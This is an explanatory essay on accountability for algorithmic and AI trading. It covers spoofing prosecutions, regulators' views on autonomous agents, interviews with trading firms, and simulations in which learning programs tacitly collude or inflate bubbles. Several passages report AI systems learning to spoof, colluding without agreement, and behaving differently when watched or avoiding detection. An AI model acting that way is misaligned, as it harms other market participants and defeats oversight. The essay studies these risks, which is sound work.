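This episode is awkward for both readings. The programs stayed closed to routine inspection because officials chose that after hearing from the firms, not because nobody could understand the code. That supports the tool reading's view that people are in charge, though the people who got their way were largely the machines' owners. Investigators also lost less than the size of the fight suggests. They could have explained Knight's failure from its code, but not the Flash Crash from any single firm's code. If a program learns its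 own strategy, its source code may describe only how it learns. Investigators would also need the learned settings from the time of the trade and a record of the data that produced them.

### How a program's design proved intent

In one criminal case, prosecutors learned how a trading program worked from Jeremiah Park, the programmer who wrote it. Park had worked on two programs with Michael Coscia, a futures trader in New Jersey, who used them for about ten weeks in 2011. If Coscia wanted to sell five copper contracts for slightly more than buyers were offering, his program posted a small order to sell at the higher price. It then posted much larger orders to buy, so that other traders saw strong demand and raised their own prices. Once someone had bought the five contracts, the program cancelled the large orders and did the same in reverse to buy the contracts back at a lower price. Each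 cycle took less than a second, and Coscia made about $1.4 million in total.

Congress had banned spoofing in 2010, and Coscia was the first person US prosecutors tried for it. Spoofing requires an intention to cancel, so the prosecutors had to prove that Coscia meant to cancel the large orders when he placed them. He testified that he had been willing to trade on all of them. His lawyers pointed out that HFT firms legally cancel most of their orders.

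In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the federal appeals court in Chicago found enough evidence of intent in how Coscia's trading programs worked. They cancelled his large orders after a fraction of a second, as soon as anyone began to fill them, or once the small order had traded. Park, who designed the programs, testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act like a decoy. On the Chicago exchange, about 36 per cent of his small orders traded, compared with 0.08 per cent of the large ones. Lawful traders also place orders that cancel under certain conditions, but they want those orders to trade if the conditions don't arise, whereas Coscia designed his large orders to avoid trading. The court upheld his conviction on all 12 counts and his three-year prison sentence.

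Automation made this case easier to prove. A floor trader accused of bluffing could say he had changed his mind, and there might be little to contradict him. Coscia's instructions were in the code before he placed an order, and the programs had carried them out thousands of times.

The person who writes such code is harder to convict. Jitesh Thakkar's company built a program for Navinder Sarao, and prosecutors charged Thakkar with helping him spoof. In 2019 a judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury couldn't agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped the case. Sarao, who intended to spoof, was held criminally liable, but that liability did not extend to everyone who helped build the program.

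### When nobody chose the strategy

Suppose a firm uses reinforcement learning to train a program that can place and cancel orders, and rewards it for profit. Nobody mentions decoys, but after millions of trials the program learns to post large orders and cancel them before they trade, because this earns more. The order records might look just like Coscia's, but no one could testify about instructions to use decoys, as Park did, because no one gave any. The staff may not know what the program has learned.

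Under the US ban on spoofing, prosecutors would struggle to say who intended to cancel. The CFTC's 2013 guidance requires some degree of intent beyond recklessness. A separate US rule against manipulation through deception covers reckless conduct, so it could apply if managers ignored obvious warnings. Their legal position would also change once someone showed them the pattern, because keeping the program running after that would be a deliberate choice. Until then, the best evidence about the firm would be the reward it set, the actions it allowed and the tests it skipped.

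Professor Zou called this problem "learned market abuse", according to NUS Law's report on a seminar about Australian markets. She included learned collusion, in which algorithms tacitly coordinate with each other. Collusion raises the same difficulty in competition law. Goldstein (2026), in slides for a European Central Bank forum, points out that authorities detect collusion between people by looking for explicit communication or shared intent, and that AI may reach the same outcome in another way. Some programs in simulated markets have learned not to undercut each other. US competition law requires an agreement, and two such programs may never have made one.

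Legislators can avoid part of the problem by not making intent part of the offence. EU and British civil law on market abuse covers orders that give, or are likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, so a regulator can fine a firm without proving that anyone meant to mislead. The control rules also apply regardless of intent. Under RTS 6, a firm whose program learns to spoof has evidently failed to make sure that the program doesn't behave in unintended ways.

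Dropping the intent requirement makes it harder to separate harmful trading from useful trading. A market maker that cancels a stale offer and a spoofer that cancels a decoy both send large numbers of orders that never trade. For human traders, the law separates the two by purpose. A learning program may do both in the same minute for the same purpose, to raise its expected profit. A regulator that punishes misleading cancellations too broadly would also penalise market makers for protecting themselves, as Canada's message fee did.

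Investigators can run a program again, which they can never do with a human suspect. They can replay the moment and change one thing at a time. For example, they could make the large order more likely to trade and see whether the program cancels it sooner. This would show what the program was doing, though not what any person meant. It works only if the firm has kept the exact version of the program and the market data it received. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, warn that a profitable system may be unacceptable in practice if no one can reconstruct which version of the model acted or who authorised it.

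Approval rules have a related gap. RTS 6 requires a named person to approve each substantial update, which suits software that changes only when a programmer changes it. A program that keeps learning overnight may be noticeably different by the end of a month, without any single change substantial enough to require approval. The firm is still liable for what the program does, but the named person approved only an earlier version of it.

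Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep?*, argued that managers who use a complex model are responsible for any difference between what it does and the simplified explanation they were given, because they chose it over a simpler model. "Just as with a human trading desk," he said, "the buck stops with the manager." Jonathan Hall is an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, but he was giving his personal opinion. He wanted loss limits, human oversight and a kill switch around any such system. He also suggested training it on the regulators' rule book, then testing whether it had learned to follow the rules or only to avoid getting caught.

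His rule gives managers a reason to avoid models they don't understand, and Hall thought it helped explain why firms were cautious at the time. The rule allocates losses well but is less reliable as a way to keep algorithms under control. Hall's example is an algorithm that learns to profit from instability. It might behave well on every normal day and then amplify the first serious shock, and holding the manager responsible afterwards would be too late to protect anyone else.

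### What changed in 2026

Hall described these systems as a possible future, but by early 2026 firms were already telling the Bank of England about strains. Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales*, reported that people in the industry thought existing methods of checking and controlling models were under pressure as AI agents moved into core processes.

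The Bank's position also changed. On 1 April, in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), its deputy governor for financial stability, rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. She defended rules that apply to any technology but said the Bank was keeping them under review. Three months later, in *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) told a conference of central bankers that these rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She said that relying on a human in the loop for all of an agent's actions was "unlikely to be realistic" and that firms might need more sophisticated governance and accountability arrangements.

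This conceded little for exchange trading, where nobody approves individual HFT orders. Breeden was talking about agents in finance generally, including ones that might pay bills or book holidays for a customer. But agents would change trading too. When someone approves a conventional algorithm, people have written the strategy and can say roughly what it will do. If an agent devises the strategy as well as carrying it out, the person who approves it is signing off on much more that they can't foresee.

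At the same event, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 (2026), Breeden compared AI models to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching. But she said that, for regulators, a human still had to be responsible for the model. These positions are compatible, because a manager can be accountable for an agent without approving its actions, as an employer is for staff. Whether this is fair or effective depends on what the manager can reasonably know and do, which is where Breeden thought the rules might be inadequate.

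Britain's FCA has taken a similar position. In December 2025 its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, said that the FCA would use the senior managers regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving AI agents, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). The following June, its chief executive said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026) that accountability "must remain clear", but also that legislation would never keep up with the technology and that traditional rule-making would no longer work in some areas. These positions are in tension because a manager is liable for failing to take reasonable steps, and without detailed rules it's harder for the manager, or a tribunal, to say in advance what those steps are.

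Rathi added that the FCA was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in its own monitoring of wholesale markets, where it handles a billion rows of data a day. Human supervisors would still make the judgements, but software would increasingly determine what they look at first.

Some older guidance covers models in general. In a 2011 letter to banks on model risk, known as SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve called for "effective challenge", meaning that informed people who didn't build a model should test it and have enough influence to get it changed. The Prudential Regulation Authority issued its own principles in 2023, parts of which were written with AI in mind. Both documents were addressed to banks, but many of the fastest trading firms aren't banks.

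On 10 June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI. The 12 practices cover areas including management oversight, testing and incident handling, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

| Measure or statement | Kind | Direct effect on a trading firm |
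|---|---|---|
| Market Access Rule, Article 17 and RTS 6, FINRA registration, senior managers regime | Binding rules | Fines, and for individuals possible bans |
| Federal Reserve letter (2011), Prudential Regulation Authority principles (2023) | Supervisory guidance | Pressure from supervisors, if the firm is a bank |
| Regulation AT | Proposal withdrawn in 2020 | None |
| Financial Stability Board's practices | International consultation | None unless national authorities adopt them |
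| Market-wide kill switch for AI trading | Idea under study | None |
| Speeches by Hall, Breeden and Rathi | Warnings and statements of policy | None by themselves |

Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026, in a speech that the Bank of England's *Speeches* feed lists as "Principals and Agents". According to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. He had already raised these dangers in 2024, and the main change since then is that the technology is closer to use. Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control single agents and groups of them.

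Firms still mostly use AI agents cautiously. Business Quarter reports an October survey by the Bank and the FCA in which 80 per cent of the financial firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Of all these respondents, 46 per cent let agents act within set restrictions, 22 per cent gave them conditional autonomy, and only 2 per cent had given any agent broad autonomy. The figures cover financial services as a whole, and Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

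If those firms go further, some may depend on the same few AI suppliers. A trading firm can't pass its legal duties to a supplier, but its managers may have little power to inspect or change the supplier's model. British authorities can supervise a supplier directly once the Treasury designates it as critical to the financial system. According to Breeden's letter, in April 2026, more than a year after that power took effect, the Treasury was still gathering evidence and had not designated any suppliers.

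The claim that someone always answers is hardest to defend when every firm has followed the rules. According to Business Quarter's summary of the November report, agents at different institutions could drain deposits or investments faster than anyone can respond, even if each agent is pursuing the objective its owner intended. No manager would then have failed to take reasonable steps, and a regulator would have no breach to punish. Breeden raised the possibility of a market-wide circuit breaker or kill switch for such an event. Officials would have to decide beforehand who could use it and what would justify stopping all trading, including by firms whose systems were working properly.

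## What traders and engineers say they understand and control

Whether managers deserve blame for what an algorithm does depends partly on how well anyone at the firm understands it. Sociologists have spent more than a decade asking people in the industry about this, and a few have sat beside traders as they worked. Surveys cover many more firms, but in much less detail.

An engineer can understand a trading program's code without knowing why it made a particular trade, and can know both without understanding how many firms' systems interact. Suppose an HFT firm's program sells 400 shares at €20.01, and a second later the price is €19.98. The code shows what the program can do and which limits it must obey. If people wrote the strategy, the code usually explains the sale too, for example with a rule to sell whenever a related futures contract drops. If the program learned its strategy from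 data, the reason for the sale lies in thousands of learned numbers that nobody chose. In either case, the code doesn't explain why the price then fell by three cents, because that depended on how other firms' systems reacted.

### Knowing the code

For *Trading at the Speed of Light* (2021), the Edinburgh sociologist Donald MacKenzie interviewed high-frequency traders, exchange staff, regulators and the companies that supply fast communication links. He argues that rivalry between exchanges and political decisions shaped much of the technology. He took a similar approach to the history of Automated Trading Desk, one of the earliest high-frequency trading firms, in *A Material Political Economy* (2016). *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) draws on his work to explain that share-index futures tend to change price just before the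 shares do. The futures trade in a data centre in Illinois and the shares in New Jersey, so firms pay for microwave links between the two. The separation goes back to decisions made in Chicago and Washington long before anyone built the links. People made these choices, but the traders at any one firm have to take the result as given.

Traders know their own strategies well, but firms often keep them from knowing anyone else's. *Organizational Ignorance* (Lange, 2016) draws on 82 interviews and on observation of traders at five HFT firms for between a few hours and six weeks. The firms kept traders ignorant of one another's strategies to prevent copying. Ken Griffin, the head of the hedge fund Citadel, had remarked that "many important ideas can be expressed in two sentences", which makes them easy to take to a rival. Secrecy also limited what Lange could observe, since traders rarely agreed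 to show her their desks and firms controlled which meetings she saw.

This secrecy makes a manager's job harder. Christian Borch, a Danish sociologist who has studied trading firms for years, describes the problem in *Stock markets are facing a major challenge*, an undated ScienceNordic article. Teams inside a firm often compete, and managers struggle to track which algorithms the teams are developing and how those algorithms affect each other. Two of the firm's own programs can end up trading with each other, which can lose money and break the law.

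So people in these firms understand the code, but each may understand only part of it. The owners chose this arrangement to protect their profits and could reverse it, so it is poor evidence that trading software has become too complex for people to understand. The arrangement does make it harder for a manager to answer for the whole system.

### Watching the system and stopping it

Firms sell high-frequency trading partly on the claim that algorithms are more rational than people. Borch and Lange (2017), in *High-frequency Trader Subjectivity*, found that emotion was still a problem, because traders grew attached to their algorithms and had to discipline themselves not to interfere. In *Cognition in High-frequency Trading*, Beverungen and Lange (2018) argue that very fast algorithms are necessarily "stupid" because elaborate calculations take too much time. This limits how far firms can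 automate the business, since people still have to notice when market conditions no longer suit an algorithm.

Min and Borch give the most detailed account of people restraining a trading system. They interviewed 18 staff at Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people, visited three times and read its internal incident reports. The firm trades futures at high speed, and since 2014 it has used only strategies that its software learned from data.

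In February 2017, a ship dragging its anchor cut both of the transatlantic cables that Tyler's network supplier used. The firm's server sat in the exchange's own data centre near Chicago, so it went on trading normally, but staff in London lost their fast connection for monitoring its orders. The head of trading tried a slower monitoring tool that the exchange provided, decided that it didn't let staff watch closely enough, and used the kill switch to pull the firm out of the market. Other firms routinely do this when they are losing too much money.

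This is good evidence of control, and it didn't require anyone to know why the model was trading as it did. But the response took almost 30 minutes, and Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes. Min and Borch think Tyler would have moved faster if the trading itself had gone wrong, but they conclude that firms may need automatic safeguards to back up the human ones.

In 2018 Tyler hired a US law firm to stage a disaster and then question Tyler's staff as a regulator would. Engineers had to loosen some of the trading system's controls to make it misbehave badly enough for the exercise. The lawyers called the existing protections "extremely strong", but Tyler still tightened some of its monitoring.

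Tyler is an unusual firm. It let the researchers use its name, perhaps because its managers hoped to set a standard for the industry, and Min and Borch believe it has gone further than most of its competitors. They checked what people told them against documents and what colleagues at other levels said, which is good reason to trust their account of Tyler. But we can't infer from that account how many firms would have switched off a profitable system because a cable broke.

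### Knowing why a model acted

Some managers won't use a model that nobody can explain. *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine-learning-driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) uses 182 interviews, 45 of them with people who applied machine learning to trading, investment or risk. One interviewee, a developer at a large British hedge fund, said the best model the team had ever built did well in a trial run on ten years of past prices (a backtest), but senior managers rejected it because the developers couldn't say where its predictions came from. Man Group and BlackRock, two very large asset managers, have also shelved models they found too opaque.

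The hedge fund may have given up less than the developer thought. Twelve of the 45 machine-learning users brought up overfitting, in which a model relies on a chance pattern in old data that won't last. If a program tests 1,000 worthless trading rules on ten years of prices, and each has a 1 per cent chance of passing, about ten will pass. Someone who can judge whether there is a reason for a rule to work can reject most of those ten. Testing the rules on prices the program didn't use also helps, but if no one can interpret the model, its developers may discover the mistake only when it starts losing money.

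These rejections count against a simple version of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, in which competition forces every firm to give up human judgement. A market maker competing on speed can't wait for a person, but a fund that holds its positions for days has time for an explanation, and its clients may ask for one. However, Hansen and Borch found a smaller number of firms that had committed entirely to complex models. If those firms keep earning more than the cautious ones, managers elsewhere may find it harder to reject such models.

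The firms that say yes face a new version of the principal-agent problem. When people delegate work, the agent usually knows more than the principal and may want something different. Borch's example is Nick Leeson, the trader whose hidden losses destroyed Barings Bank in 1995. A bank can manage a trader like Leeson with contracts, bonuses and supervisors, and can question him if it suspects something. *Machine learning, knowledge risk, and principal-agent problems in automated trading* (Borch, 2022) drew on 213 interviews to compare human-written and machine-learned systems. Borch found that people lacked insight into how and why some of the learned systems arrived at their trading rules. He saw particular risks when market conditions changed dramatically.

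In this case, neither the firm's owners nor anyone they could ask understands the program as well as the owners would like. Firms can't motivate a program with bonuses, so they limit what it can do, for example by capping how much it can invest. A cap works even if nobody understands the program's strategy, but choosing the right limits is harder when nobody can foresee what the program might do.

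Several people interviewed for *The end of theory?* (Svetlova and Arnoldi, 2026) thought they had largely dealt with this. The paper draws on 22 interviews across finance, from investment firms to central banks. Some firms use tools that rank the factors behind each prediction, but a ranking can leave out most of what a person wants to know. One interviewee described software that listed length of employment as a factor in judging a loan application. The applicant couldn't tell whether she had been in her job for too long or not long enough.

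Svetlova and Arnoldi conclude that such tools don't provide genuine causal explanations. Whether they do depends partly on which cause one wants to know. An engineer can find out how the model treats length of employment by changing that number and running the model again, but this won't show whether long service really makes a borrower riskier. Similarly, a trading firm's engineers may establish that the model sold because trading volume had risen, and still not know whether rising volume will predict falling prices next month. Some firms work hard to explain what their models do. Borch and Min, in *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability*, studied one that was trying to explain the predictions of its own neural network.

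Even Borch's own work leaves it unclear how much trading now depends on learned strategies. He writes in the ScienceNordic article that self-learning algorithms "dominate the financial markets". Min and Borch, whose fieldwork ended in 2020, wrote that most algorithms still carried out instructions defined by people. The balance may have changed since then, but the ScienceNordic article gives no count. *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026), the University of Copenhagen's announcement of Borch's new book, calls the systems "trading automatons" and describes them as opaque "even to their designers".

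Hansen and Borch used 182 interviews and Min and Borch used 189, both from the same years and largely the same team. Borch's 213 interviews probably overlap with both sets, so although the three papers agree, they are closer to one large study than to three. Most of the interviews took place before firms had anything like today's AI agents.

### Knowing how many firms' systems interact

Min and Borch compare automated markets to the nuclear plant at Three Mile Island, which the sociologist Charles Perrow used to explain what he called "normal accidents". He thought serious accidents were bound to happen in systems whose parts affect each other in unexpected ways and react too quickly for anyone to step in. Extra safety devices can make matters worse, because they add new ways for the parts to interact.

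During the Flash Crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, for example, many HFT firms' systems stopped trading just when sellers needed buyers, because two sources of price data didn't match. HFT firms buy fast price data directly from each exchange, and many check it against the slower public data that combines all the exchanges. If the two differ, the data may be wrong, so the firm's software stops trading. That afternoon, the New York Stock Exchange's direct data was late by an average of 0.008 seconds, but its public data for several shares was more than 20 seconds late.

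SEC and CFTC staff concluded that these withdrawals had not played a dominant role. Later researchers disagreed, and MacKenzie thought they might have led to much of the disorderly trading. If so, he wrote, "individually prudent" behaviour caused collective turmoil. The engineers at each firm would have understood their own data check, but they couldn't see how many other firms had a similar one, or that all of them were about to use it.

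A bank that clears trades may see more than the trading firms do. Hansen and Borch visited the clearing division of a large European bank, which settles trades for many clients and lends them money to trade with. The bank's local exchange alone produced four million transactions a day. Its risk team had built a neural network to spot clients whose trading suddenly differed from their past behaviour. If a client that normally made one trade a second made 10,000, the risk managers would phone to ask whether everything was all right.

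The bank could see what its clients traded but not the strategies behind it, and it could not see firms that used another bank. Exchanges and regulators see more of the orders, but nobody appears to understand how these systems interact while it is happening. Even afterwards, investigators have sometimes been able to explain only part of what happened.

Probably nobody had this understanding before computers either, as the crash of 1962 suggests. On the old trading floor, though, the specialist had a duty to buy when others were selling. Today's duties are weaker. The London Stock Exchange's standard agreement requires market makers in derivatives to be present for only half of a normal trading day, and CME's Amsterdam market excuses its market makers from being present when prices are extremely volatile.

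Min and Borch suggest that regulators consider requiring market makers to stay in turbulent markets, as a way to reduce the harm from interactions that nobody understands. Such a rule would conflict with the caution they admired at Tyler, whose staff left the market as soon as they couldn't watch it properly. Min and Borch accept that the rule would need an exception for emergencies, but in a crash many firms could claim that exception at the same time.

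### What "uses agentic AI" means

Surveys can show whether the firms in these studies are unusual, if the survey questions are precise enough. Svetlova and Arnoldi cite the 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the FCA. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* gives a much-quoted figure from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Lyudvig's *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (2026) reports on capital-markets firms. The table adds the October 2026 survey by the Bank and the FCA.

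| Survey | Share of firms | What the firms reported |
|---|---|---|
| Bank and FCA, 2024 | 75% | Using AI |
| Bank and FCA, 2024 | 34% | "Complete understanding" of the AI they use |
| Bank and FCA, 2024 | 46% | "Partial understanding" of it |
| Cambridge | 52% | Using agentic AI |
| Lyudvig, November 2026 | Nearly half | Having generative AI, which produces text or code, in regular use |
| Bank and FCA, October 2026 | 80% | Using agents to support decisions that people control |
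| Bank and FCA, October 2026 | 2% | Giving any agent broad autonomy |

The October 2026 survey put both of its questions to the same firms, yet one answer suggests that agents are nearly everywhere in British finance and the other that they are almost nowhere. The Cambridge figure of 52 per cent lies between the two and doesn't show what the agents do. Gong's definition of agentic finance, for instance, includes semi-autonomous systems that only monitor markets or help people decide. A firm would count as a user whether its agent summarised the overnight news for traders or placed orders unsupervised. The Cambridge figure also counts firms rather than trades, and covers lenders and other businesses that may never send an order to an exchange.

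*An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises taking claims about the adoption of AI agents "with a pinch of salt", because the industry has no clear definition of the technology and no good way to measure what it earns. Banks do seem to be giving agents more to do. In July, *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) reported that large US banks were assigning them real jobs in trading, treasury and wealth management. But an agent with a job on a trading desk may be doing research or paperwork rather than deciding what to buy.

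Traders expect to keep that decision for some time. In *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reported in November that they cited the danger of an agent going rogue and the value of human relationships. Buy-side traders, who place orders for investment firms, often have to find someone willing to take the other side of a large or awkward trade, and that can depend on trust. They also have an interest in believing that software can't replace them, just as a bank that has spent heavily on agents has an interest in saying that the agents work.

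Their forecast is about agents that would take over the trader's job, so it reveals little about the work traders have already handed over. The dealer who handled the nurse's pension order could truthfully have said that autonomous trading was a long way off, even as a conventional algorithm filled that order on the next screen.

Self-reports are more reliable about which models people rejected, who is allowed to use the kill switch and what worries them than about how well they understand a system. A researcher can check much of the first group against records. Reports of understanding are harder to compare, because an engineer who has studied a neural network closely may report only partial understanding, while a manager who has seen a list of important factors may claim to understand it completely. The 34 per cent who reported complete understanding in 2024 may also have been using much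 simpler AI than the rest. A better test would be to ask a firm's staff to predict what their model would do in market conditions it had never been run on, and then run it.

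## What learning agents do in simulated markets

In a simulated market, researchers can easily run a program in conditions it has never met. They can also inspect every program, record everything it does, and rerun the same market with one thing changed. Economists have begun using such simulations to study how software trades when it learns its own strategy. The most detailed experiments use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a table of the payoffs it expects.

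### How a program updates its table

Each entry in the table, or Q-value, estimates how much profit one action will bring in one situation, both immediately and later on. After every trade the program corrects one entry and leaves the rest alone:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + ρ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α (alpha) is the weight on the latest experience, and ρ (rho) is the value today of a euro of profit next period. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) set α at 0.01 and ρ at 0.95 in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*.

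Suppose the old estimate for a large order is 1,000, the order earns 60, and the best estimate in the next situation is also 1,000. The latest experience is then worth 60 + 0.95 × 1,000, or 1,010. The new estimate is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,010, or 1,000.1. One good trade raises the estimate by only 0.1, so the program needs an enormous amount of practice.

The agent makes many of its early choices at random, so it also learns about actions that look bad. It has only situations, actions and profits to learn from, with no theory of how the market works and no information that rivals exist.

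### Two traders and a cartel

In the simulated market of Dou and colleagues, each period has a new contract, such as an option about to expire, which pays out its true value at the end. Two speculators know that value in advance and use Q-learning programs to decide how much to trade. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Another group of investors ignores the news, buying when the price is below its usual level and selling when it is above. A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders and sets the price. Each program's inputs are the current contract's value, the last contract's value and the last price. It chooses among 15 order sizes, so its Q-table has 46,500 entries.

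The researchers judged the programs against what competitors would earn and what a cartel would earn. Suppose a contract usually worth €100 will pay €112 this time, and each contract the speculators buy raises the price by one cent. The researchers' formulas then give the first two rows of this table, and the third row shows what happens if one cartel member cheats.

| | A buys | B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
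|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 400 | 400 | €108.00 | €1,600 | €1,600 |
| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 300 | 300 | €106.00 | €1,800 | €1,800 |
| A cheats | 450 | 300 | €107.50 | €2,025 | €1,350 |

When both buy 400, neither can gain by changing its order. Both would earn more if each bought 300, but then either could earn even more by buying extra while the other stayed at 300. Economists therefore expect such an arrangement to collapse unless its members can punish cheating. When the speculators hold back, the price is also further from the contract's value, at €106 instead of €108, so it reflects less of what they know.

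The researchers measured how far the programs moved from competition towards a cartel:

collusion index = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

They ran the market 1,000 times. With little noise trading, the index averaged about 0.75, and the programs earned about 10 per cent more than they would have by competing. The index makes the effect look larger than it is, because even a perfect cartel of two would earn only 12.5 per cent more than two competitors. Still, the programs achieved most of that possible gain without exchanging messages.

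Each program made an average profit of about 54 in the model's own units, and the investors who ignored the news lost about 108. Two competing speculators would have taken about 98 from the same investors just by knowing what the contracts were worth, so collusion added only about 10 to the loss. Dou and colleagues suggest that these investors could include amateurs who follow price charts, as well as pension funds and insurers that buy such contracts as a hedge.

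### Punishment without a plan

With little noise, the last price shows how aggressively the speculators traded. In the example, €106 means that both held back, and €107.50 means that at least one didn't. The trained programs responded to this difference. When the researchers added an unexpected order equal to 0.25 per cent of a speculator's usual trade, the programs didn't react in the next period. The reaction to orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent was much the same. Both programs traded aggressively in the next period, less so in the one after, and then held back again.

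The researchers also forced one program to trade aggressively for one period. It earned more and its rival lost money, but in the next period both traded aggressively and both lost. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, because a price beyond some threshold sets off a spell of competition, and the prospect of those losses makes cheating unprofitable. When the researchers withheld the last price from the programs, the collusion index fell to zero. This is the best evidence in the study that the extra profit came from the programs' reactions to each other.

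The two programs learned this behaviour by trial and error. While both were still choosing at random, large orders earned the most, so both came to favour them. Large orders then did badly against each other, and both programs lowered their estimates of what large orders would earn. Eventually small orders had the higher estimate, but only when the last price move was moderate. Both programs began to choose small orders in that situation, which kept the next price move moderate too and raised the estimates for small orders. After a big price move, large orders still had the higher estimate, so the programs went back to them for a while. In a human cartel this would be called a threat, but neither program contains a representation of a threat.

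### Caution learned from bad luck

The researchers then made the noise a thousand times larger, so that each program could learn almost nothing about the other from the last price. Each program still earned about 54. But when they forced one program to trade aggressively, the other didn't react, and the first returned to its usual order.

These profits came from a bias in how the programs learn. For example, the large order might have an estimate of 1,000 and a smaller order an estimate of 999. If random trades push the price the wrong way and the large order loses 150, its new estimate is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × (−150 + 950), or 998. The program then switches to the smaller order and rarely tries the large one again, so the effect of the unlucky loss is rarely corrected. If the large order had earned 250 instead, its estimate would have risen to 1,002. The program would have kept using it,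 and ordinary results would have brought the estimate back down.

Overestimates are therefore corrected, while underestimates tend to last. Luck affects the results of large orders more, so the programs become too cautious about placing them. One overcautious trader would lose money to its rival, but when both are overcautious, both gain. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity" and the price-trigger strategy "artificial intelligence".

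Two further tests fit this account. Increasing ρ from 0.05 to 0.95, which made the programs weigh later profits more heavily, strengthened collusion when noise was low but had little effect when it was high. That makes sense if only the low-noise programs depend on the prospect of future losses. At intermediate levels of noise, where neither mechanism works well, the index was lower than at either extreme.

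### Pushing prices past their value

These programs only react to what has already happened. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Dou, Goldstein and Ji of programs that also plan ahead, anticipating how a trade now will change the situations they face later. The study's market includes trend followers, who buy because the price has been rising, and arbitrageurs, who bet that prices will return to their true value but can't trade enough to bring them back.

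If good news raises a share's true value from €20 to €21, the planning programs buy together and push the price to €21.50. Trend followers then buy too and push it to €22. The programs sell to them at about €21.80, and the price falls back to €21. A trend follower who bought at €21.80 has lost 80 cents a share, mostly to the programs' owners. These prices are invented because Dou's summary does not give the size of the effect. According to Goldstein, programs that only reacted did not learn to do this.

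Inflating a bubble together is harder to sustain than holding back. Once the price is far above the true value, each program could gain by selling before the other, so the plan is likely to fail just when it is most valuable. If no large bubble forms, the programs have little way to punish one that abandons the plan. They overcame both problems with a more elaborate set of price triggers, and their trading made the market considerably more fragile when trend following was strong.

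The result is more worrying than the collusion study's because unstable prices also hurt people who never trade with the programs. Hall warned of a similar case in his 2024 speech, an algorithm that learns to profit from instability. But the result depends on there being enough trend followers to exploit, and in a real market some of them would presumably give up after repeated losses.

What a program learns also depends on the reward people choose for it. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Zheng (2026) gave learning traders three rewards in a pilot that used hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. Traders rewarded for following the herd produced the most frequent but shortest spells of market stress, while those rewarded for manipulation produced the fewest and longest. Zheng rewarded manipulation directly, whereas Dou, Goldstein and Ji rewarded only profit.

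### Traders built on language models

A large language model learns mainly from text, and its owner can instruct it in words. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built a simulated share market with an order book and gave language models different roles, such as value investor, trend follower or market maker. Each round, every agent wrote down its reasoning and placed orders. One agent, told to profit from inefficiencies, divided an expected dividend of $1.40 by an interest rate of 5 per cent and valued the share at $28. The price was $29, so it offered to sell 1,000 shares at $29.50.

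The agents kept to their roles even when this lost them money. Lopez-Lira concludes that they aim to follow instructions accurately, not to maximize profit. A Q-learning program, by contrast, has a reward and no instructions. These agents fit the tool reading better, because trustees who rule out tobacco shares also want their mandate followed even at a loss. However, the first version of the paper dates from November 2024, and today's much more capable models may behave differently.

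Agents that follow their instructions can still produce a result that nobody asked for. Lopez-Lira's simulated market developed bubbles or reacted too little to news, depending on the mix of roles. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) found that language-model traders in another simulation expected recent price movements to continue. The traders also showed the disposition effect, a tendency to sell shares that have gained and keep those that have lost. Human investors have both habits, and the simulated market reproduced patterns that economists had found in experiments with people in the 1980s.

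Agents in a real market might also act alike because they run on the same few models. Lopez-Lira suggests that if many firms build on similar models, their agents could all respond to an event in the same way and amplify it. Constantin (2026), in *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, reports that Breeden gave a similar warning in June 2026 about trading agents reacting in unison. This problem differs from collusion, in which programs profit from each other's restraint, because agents that all sell at once mostly hurt each other.

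Central banks are preparing to test this. BIS launched *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank in June 2026. The project will have language models manage simulated investment portfolios and compare their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules. It aims to find out what makes the models' decisions more or less similar. According to a poster for the project, it will also examine what happens under stress and test ways of changing the agents' behaviour. BIS lists the project as ongoing and reports no results on its page.

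The language models in Logos would take over the job of the portfolio manager, who decided to buy the shares in the nurse's pension order, rather than the later decisions that software made. They are currently too slow for high-frequency trading. Lopez-Lira had to run his market in rounds because the models couldn't respond in real time.

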